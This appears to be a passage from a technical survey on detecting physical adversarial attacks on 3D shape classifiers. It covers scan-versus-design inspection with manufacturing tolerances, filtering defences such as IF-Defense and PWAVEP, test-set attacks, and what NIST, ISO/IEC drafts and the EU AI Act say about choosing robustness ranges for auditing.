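Researchers asked the participants in these studies to look at pictures. Outside a study, an adversarial object or lamp has to escape other kinds of detection. A passer-by may walk round the object, an inspector may measure it against its design file, and a filter may process the sensor data before the model does. An auditor judges whether the evidence supports a claim that a model is robust, and may never see the object.

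| Observer | Has, unlike a study participant | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Knowledge of the place and a view from several sides | A reason to look for changes |
| Inspector | The design file and a 3D scanner | A record of the light at the time of the attack |
| Automatic filter | The exact coordinates that the model receives | The original object |
| Auditor | Test records and access to the model | The objects that an attacker will use |

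### Passers-by

Many people may pass an attacked road sign, and each has a chance to notice the change. If each passer-by independently has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report reaches 50% after 69 people. A study with 100 participants could easily miss a 1% rate, because there is a 37% chance that none of them would notice anything. Passing an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points wouldn't rule out a 1% rate either.

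People who notice a bent sign may not suspect an attack, since wind and careless drivers bend signs too. Gilmer and colleagues say that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability or more time before discovery, but that many attacks would work without this. Visibility mainly affects how long those attacks last.

### Comparing a scan with the design

An inspector with the design file can measure the surface instead of judging it by eye. The scanner records points in its own coordinates, so software first has to turn and shift the scan until it lies on the design. A common method, called iterative closest point, starts from a rough alignment and repeats two steps. It pairs each scanned point $s_i$ with the nearest point $q_i$ on the design, then finds the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

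$$\sum_i \big((R s_i + t - q_i)\cdot n_i\big)^2$$

where $n_i$ is the design's normal at $q_i$. This is the same point-to-plane distance that Liu and Hu used for their attack. When the alignment stops changing, the distance that remains at each point is its deviation from the design. The scan must keep its real size, because software that rescaled it to fit would erase a uniform swelling.

No factory makes a surface exactly as designed, so engineering drawings include a tolerance. Under ISO 1101, the international standard for tolerances of shape and position, a surface-profile tolerance of 1 mm normally means the real surface may lie up to 0.5 mm to either side of the designed one.

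Suppose the object from the ripple example, 300 mm across, has this 0.5 mm tolerance, and the scanner's error, including alignment, never exceeds 0.1 mm. A reading of 0.55 mm could come from a surface that is only 0.45 mm out, so the inspector can be certain that the object breaks the tolerance only if a reading exceeds 0.6 mm.

The attacker may start from a spot that was already 0.5 mm too low. Raising it by 1 mm only brings it to the upper edge of the tolerance, and the attacker can add almost 0.2 mm more before a reading above 0.6 mm becomes certain. If $T$ is the permitted deviation to either side and $u$ is the largest scanner error, the inspector is sure to catch only changes larger than

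$$2(T+u) = 2(0.5+0.1) = 1.2 \text{ mm}$$

A scanner five times as accurate would lower the detection threshold only to 1.04 mm. Comparing the object with a scan from the day it was installed would help much more. The manufacturing tolerance would no longer matter, only the errors of the two scans, so the inspector would catch any change above $4u$, or 0.4 mm, as long as ordinary wear hasn't altered the object.

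The table applies the tolerance to some of the earlier examples, assuming that the object matched its design exactly before the attack.

| Change | Furthest movement | Outside tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple repeating every 3 mm | 0.3 mm | No |
| Ripple repeating every 75 mm | 0.3 mm | No |
| Sphere swollen by 1% | 1.5 mm | Yes |
| One point pulled out by 0.3 units | 45 mm | Yes |

The inspector and the passer-by would disagree about two of these changes. The inspector would accept the short ripple because it is within the tolerance, but a passer-by would see strong stripes across the surface at arm's length. The inspector would reject the swelling because it exceeds the tolerance everywhere, but few people would notice it.

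Adding a slope limit of 10 degrees would catch the short ripple. It falls 0.6 mm from crest to trough over a distance of 1.5 mm, an average slope of 22 degrees. Scanner errors could change the measured drop by at most 0.2 mm, so the measured slope would still be at least about 15 degrees. The long ripple has an average slope of less than 1 degree and would pass. The scanned points must be close enough together to record both the crests and the troughs.

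The alignment can also hide a change. Suppose an attacker raises the middle fifth of a flat panel by 0.7 mm. The alignment minimises squared distances over the whole panel, so it shifts the scan down by 0.14 mm. The raised area then measures 0.56 mm and passes, while the untouched area measures −0.14 mm. Aligning the scan by the panel's mounting holes instead would give the true 0.7 mm, unless the attacker had moved the holes too.

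Any of these checks would detect the changes to the adversarial traffic cone in the earlier study, whose vertices moved 33 mm on average. But a cone that a lorry has driven over would fail the same checks, so a deviation from the design doesn't prove an attack. To tell the two apart, the inspector would need to know what ordinary damage looks like or test whether the cone fools the model.

Scanning an object won't reveal a lighting attack, because the attack doesn't change the object. Once the attacker removes the lamp, the only evidence is whatever cameras or light meters recorded during the attack.

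### Filters on sensor data

An automatic filter checks or cleans every input before it reaches the model, usually without a reference shape. Miao and colleagues tested four defences of this kind against three earlier attacks and their own $\epsilon$-isometric attack, which tries to preserve the surface's curvature. One defence deletes points at random, and another deletes isolated points. DUP-Net also deletes isolated points, then adds new ones with a trained network. IF-Defense restores the surface with a trained network. The table shows how often each attack still fooled PointNet.

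| Attack | No defence | Random deletion | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 32.2% | 24.3% | 13.4% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| GeoA3 | 40.9% | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Mesh Attack | 93.4% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 78.3% | 49.1% |
| ε-isometric | 99.8% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 78.6% | 60.5% |

Mesh Attack survives outlier removal best because it leaves few isolated points, but Miao and colleagues say people can easily see its distortions. Surviving outlier removal is therefore poor evidence that people wouldn't notice an attack.

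Under IF-Defense, the order reverses and the $\epsilon$-isometric attack does better. Miao and colleagues attribute this to its lack of outliers and unnatural deformations. But outlier removal lowered its success by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for Mesh Attack, which is unexpected if the attack produces no outliers. Randomly deleting points lowered its success by 20 percentage points, so the attack may depend on having all its points.

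These figures measure how well each defence repairs the data, not how well it detects an attack. An operator could use a defence as a detector by running the model before and after cleaning and raising an alarm if the answer changes. Outlier removal would rarely detect Mesh Attack this way, since the model usually gives the attacker's answer both times. The operator would also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often cleaning changes the answer for an untouched object, but the table covers only attacked objects.

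A network can also filter out adversarial changes without anyone intending it to. In *SAGA*, Stolik, Lang and Avidan passed altered animal shapes through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into a short code and rebuilds it. The animals had been altered with an attack by Rampini and colleagues that uses smooth deformations to fool classifiers. Before the autoencoder, 86% of them fooled the classifier, and afterwards only 1.6% did. But when Stolik and colleagues designed an attack against the autoencoder itself, the classifier mislabeled 82.5% of the rebuilt animals.

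### Objects that someone prints and scans

A printed object has to keep its adversarial effect despite printer and scanner errors. Miao and colleagues used two methods to prepare their attack for these errors. The usual method optimises the attack's average result over random changes such as rotations. Their own method, MaxOT, searches for the rotations that hinder the attack most and optimises the attack to work under them.

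They printed 50 objects made with each method, scanned them, and attacked PointNet with the scans. The usual method succeeded 72.36% of the time (76.20% in simulation) and MaxOT 80.12% (82.50% in simulation). Testing 50 objects once each can only give multiples of 2%, so the rates for the printed objects must average several scans or samples of each object. With so few objects, the gap between the methods could easily be due to chance, although MaxOT also did better in simulation on all three classifiers.

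Preparing for rotations made the objects less like the originals. The average Chamfer distance rose from 0.0031 for the version in the main comparison to 0.0074 with either method, and the change in Gaussian curvature roughly doubled.

Miao and colleagues say that earlier attacks lost their effect after printing because rough or self-intersecting surfaces caused scanning errors. Their experiment included only their own attack, and the claim doesn't fit the result for Mesh Attack, which still fooled PointNet with 12 of 15 printed objects. Mesh Attack had already succeeded on all 15 before printing, so the two attacks' success rates aren't directly comparable.

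A scan that still fools the model helps the inspector because it must contain the change that fools the model, at least as a pattern across many points. Whether the inspector can tell that pattern from ordinary variation depends on the tolerance and on having a reference.

### A detector that had never seen the original

Stolik and colleagues also trained a network to tell altered meshes from clean ones. Their attack makes an autoencoder rebuild the wrong shape, such as a cube when given a sphere. It mainly uses gradual variations across the surface and penalises changes in edge lengths and in each vertex's position relative to its neighbours. For human faces it also penalises vertex movement, especially where the mesh has small triangles, and for animals it penalises changes in normals.

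Each attack had its own detector. Each detector was trained without one class, such as one animal species or one person's face, and then tested on that class.

| Attack | Detector accuracy, faces | Detector accuracy, animals |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 53.69% | 49.80% |
| Earlier point-cloud attack | 98.56% | 90.90% |

If half the shapes were altered, guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the detector learned almost nothing useful about SAGA. But this shows only that one kind of detector failed on unfamiliar classes. It could learn from only four of the five animal species, and it had no original to compare with. An inspector with the original mesh could find the change at once by subtracting one set of vertex positions from the other.

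The earlier attack was also easy to detect. It was designed for point clouds, where the order of the points doesn't matter, so on a mesh it sometimes swapped the positions of vertices and tangled the surface. The detector could pick this up because its input included the order of the vertices.

The paper includes a quiz in which readers pick out the altered animals among six pictures, but it reports no results from people, so the detector's failure doesn't show that people would fail too.

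### PWAVEP and rapid variation

The defence in *PWAVEP* assumes that attacks designed to be imperceptible vary rapidly from point to point. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the positions into slow and rapid variations across these links. It then scores each point by how isolated it is and how strongly the rapid variation there affects the model. It deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and, for the next 9%, removes the band of variation that affects the model most.

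The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 objects altered by five attacks, including GSDA, which directly changes a point cloud's slow and rapid variations. The fourth column shows accuracy with a simpler defence that removes all variation more rapid than a fixed cutoff.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Fixed cutoff | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
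| GeoA3 | 0% | 62.3% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| GSDA | 0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| SI-Adv | 0% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 60.1% | 66.5% |

PWAVEP helped least against HiT-ADV, which moves neighbouring points together. Against this attack, the fixed cutoff was hardly better than outlier removal, which is expected if much of the displacement varies slowly across the shape.

On untouched objects, PWAVEP lowered accuracy by about 1%. An operator could use it as a detector by comparing the model's answers before and after cleaning. This would catch at least 75% of the examples from the first four attacks and at least 61% from HiT-ADV. The false-alarm rate could be higher than 1%, because cleaning may also correct some of the model's ordinary mistakes, and those changes would raise alarms without lowering accuracy.

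Removing outliers from an adversarial point cloud can help a model recognise the object even when it moves the cloud further from the original. After outlier removal, the Chamfer distance between the SI-Adv examples for PointNet and their originals rose from 0.00058 to 0.0016, because the filter had deleted parts of the surface. PointNet went from recognising none of the objects to recognising 63% of them.

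The paper's argument about what is imperceptible is weaker. It uses the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance points must move to turn one cloud into the other. When changes of equal total size varied more rapidly, this distance fell while the Chamfer distance stayed nearly constant. The paper concludes that rapid changes are less noticeable, but in the vision experiments people usually noticed slow errors less, at least from close up. The changes in this test were also large. If the clouds had the usual 1,024 points, each point would have moved about 0.06, or 9 mm on an object 300 mm across.

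An attacker can also avoid rapid variation, as SAGA does. Stolik and colleagues tested SAGA on an autoencoder they had trained on smoothed shapes as a defence, and in their example the autoencoder still rebuilt the wrong shape. The five attacks used to test PWAVEP targeted only the classifier, so those results don't show how well PWAVEP would work against an attack designed to account for the defence too.

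NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that many published defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them. It also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them. An auditor should therefore ask for a test in which the attacker knows how the filter works.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

An auditor should first ask whether the attacker cares about being noticed. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker could change the sign subtly, but that takes skill and may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in storms, so the car's designers already have to deal with missing signs.

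Known attacks fit this argument. NIST reports more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, some with masks or pictures of other people. In a later fraud case, a man used wigs. A study of 4,600 webpages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising a perturbation.

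An attacker may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker tries ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model misclassifies 3% of ordinary objects, an attacker who picks 23 at random has an even chance of finding at least one error. A defence that lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary objects makes this attack easier.

An auditor can estimate when such a trade is worthwhile. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ and raises accuracy under attack by $g$, it gives more correct answers overall when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

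$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy from 97% to 93% and raises accuracy under attack from 10% to 60% is worthwhile if more than 4/54, or 7.4%, of inputs come from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of pixel-attack defences in which this threshold was 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is rarely true. For example, missing one stop sign is worse than misreading many parking signs.

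### Why small changes are still worth testing

Gilmer and colleagues don't think researchers should stop studying small perturbations. They argue that an error is worth removing however someone found it, but that researchers should present this work as a study of how models learn and not claim that it improves security.

The paper also records a disagreement among its authors. One part argues that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how common errors are. A model may be wrong on only a tiny share of possible shapes, but an attacker can exploit this reliably if a simple calculation leads to one of those shapes and the same shape also fools other models.

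Testing a model with small changes may also reveal weaknesses that matter even without an attacker. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under small adversarial changes and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause. Their evidence concerns images, but the idea is easy to apply to shapes. If moving a surface by 0.3 mm changes a model's answer, and the factory's tolerance is 0.5 mm, the model may also fail on some normally manufactured objects.

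Resistance to small changes doesn't extend to larger or different ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit model with a leading defence, which had resisted many attacks within its limit on pixel changes. When they changed only the background and left the digits readable, the model got every example wrong. They also drew a random line across each digit, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

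### What standards and the law require

Official guidance generally leaves the choice of perturbations to the developer. NIST lists perceptibility and size as common constraints on attacks, but its discussion of these attacks gives no numerical limits. It also describes imperceptible changes as small enough for people to recognise the image correctly. This is a weaker standard than being unnoticeable, because people can label an image correctly and still notice the change.

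Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, and developers must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no numerical range and doesn't limit this duty to changes that people can't see.

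The most detailed guidance on choosing a range is in ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), a draft international standard. Developers should start from the conditions in which they intend the system to work, and specify which perturbations it should withstand, how these vary and how strong they can be. They should justify the choice, and they must also justify the thresholds for acceptable performance. They must test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. One of the draft's examples is varying light for a vision system that works in daylight hours.

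A companion draft by ISO/IEC (2022) gives numerical examples of such conditions for a face detector, which needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically more than 70% of the face visible. The detector performs worse when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. None of these limits depends on whether a person would notice the difference between two pictures.

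ISO 34503 sets out how to describe the conditions in which an automated driving system should work, including weather and lighting. An auditor could use such a description to set a range for the sun's height or the brightness of street lamps.

The 2022 draft also distinguishes stability, where a model's output stays the same when the input changes, from sensitivity, where the output changes too. Stability is desirable if the input change is noise, and sensitivity is desirable if it carries information. A model that identifies car makes should ignore a small dent, but one that assesses crash damage should respond to it, so a limit on shape change that suits one system can be wrong for another.

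### A range from operating conditions

An auditor can justify a range of shape or lighting changes either by the conditions the system will encounter in use or by what people fail to notice, but the two justifications need different evidence.

| | Operating conditions | Invisibility |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Measurements of real objects and light | Experiments with people |
| Example for shape | Deviations of up to 0.5 mm, from the factory's tolerance | Dents that observers can't detect from 2 metres |
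| Example for light | Every setting of the lamps in a warehouse | Turns of a lamp that observers fail to notice |
| When to check it again | The factory, site or season changes | The viewing distance, object or background changes |

The factory's tolerance lets an auditor test shape without making any claim about human vision. On the object 300 mm across, the 0.5 mm tolerance is 0.0033 in the units of the attack papers, about a sixth of the 0.02 movement limit that Liu and Hu used. It allows the short ripple, which people would see, but rules out the 1% swelling, which they probably wouldn't.

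The intended operating conditions don't cover everything an attacker might do. For example, the developer may not have expected a projector pattern or a traffic cone with moulded dents. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft separates robustness within the intended conditions from robustness outside them, so a report can state both. If the claim is about security, the auditor also has to ask what attackers could physically do and what would stop them. Limiting the range to changes people wouldn't notice makes sense only if an observer would notice larger ones and act in time.

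The auditor also needs to know how the developer searched the range. If 300 randomly chosen shapes within the tolerance cause no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such shapes. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and may find one of the remaining failures. A mathematical proof could rule out every failure in the range. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is a standard on using such methods, but NIST says they are limited by the computation they require and by difficulty with large networks. An attack that finds no errors in the range is weaker evidence than a proof. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later attacks showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported.
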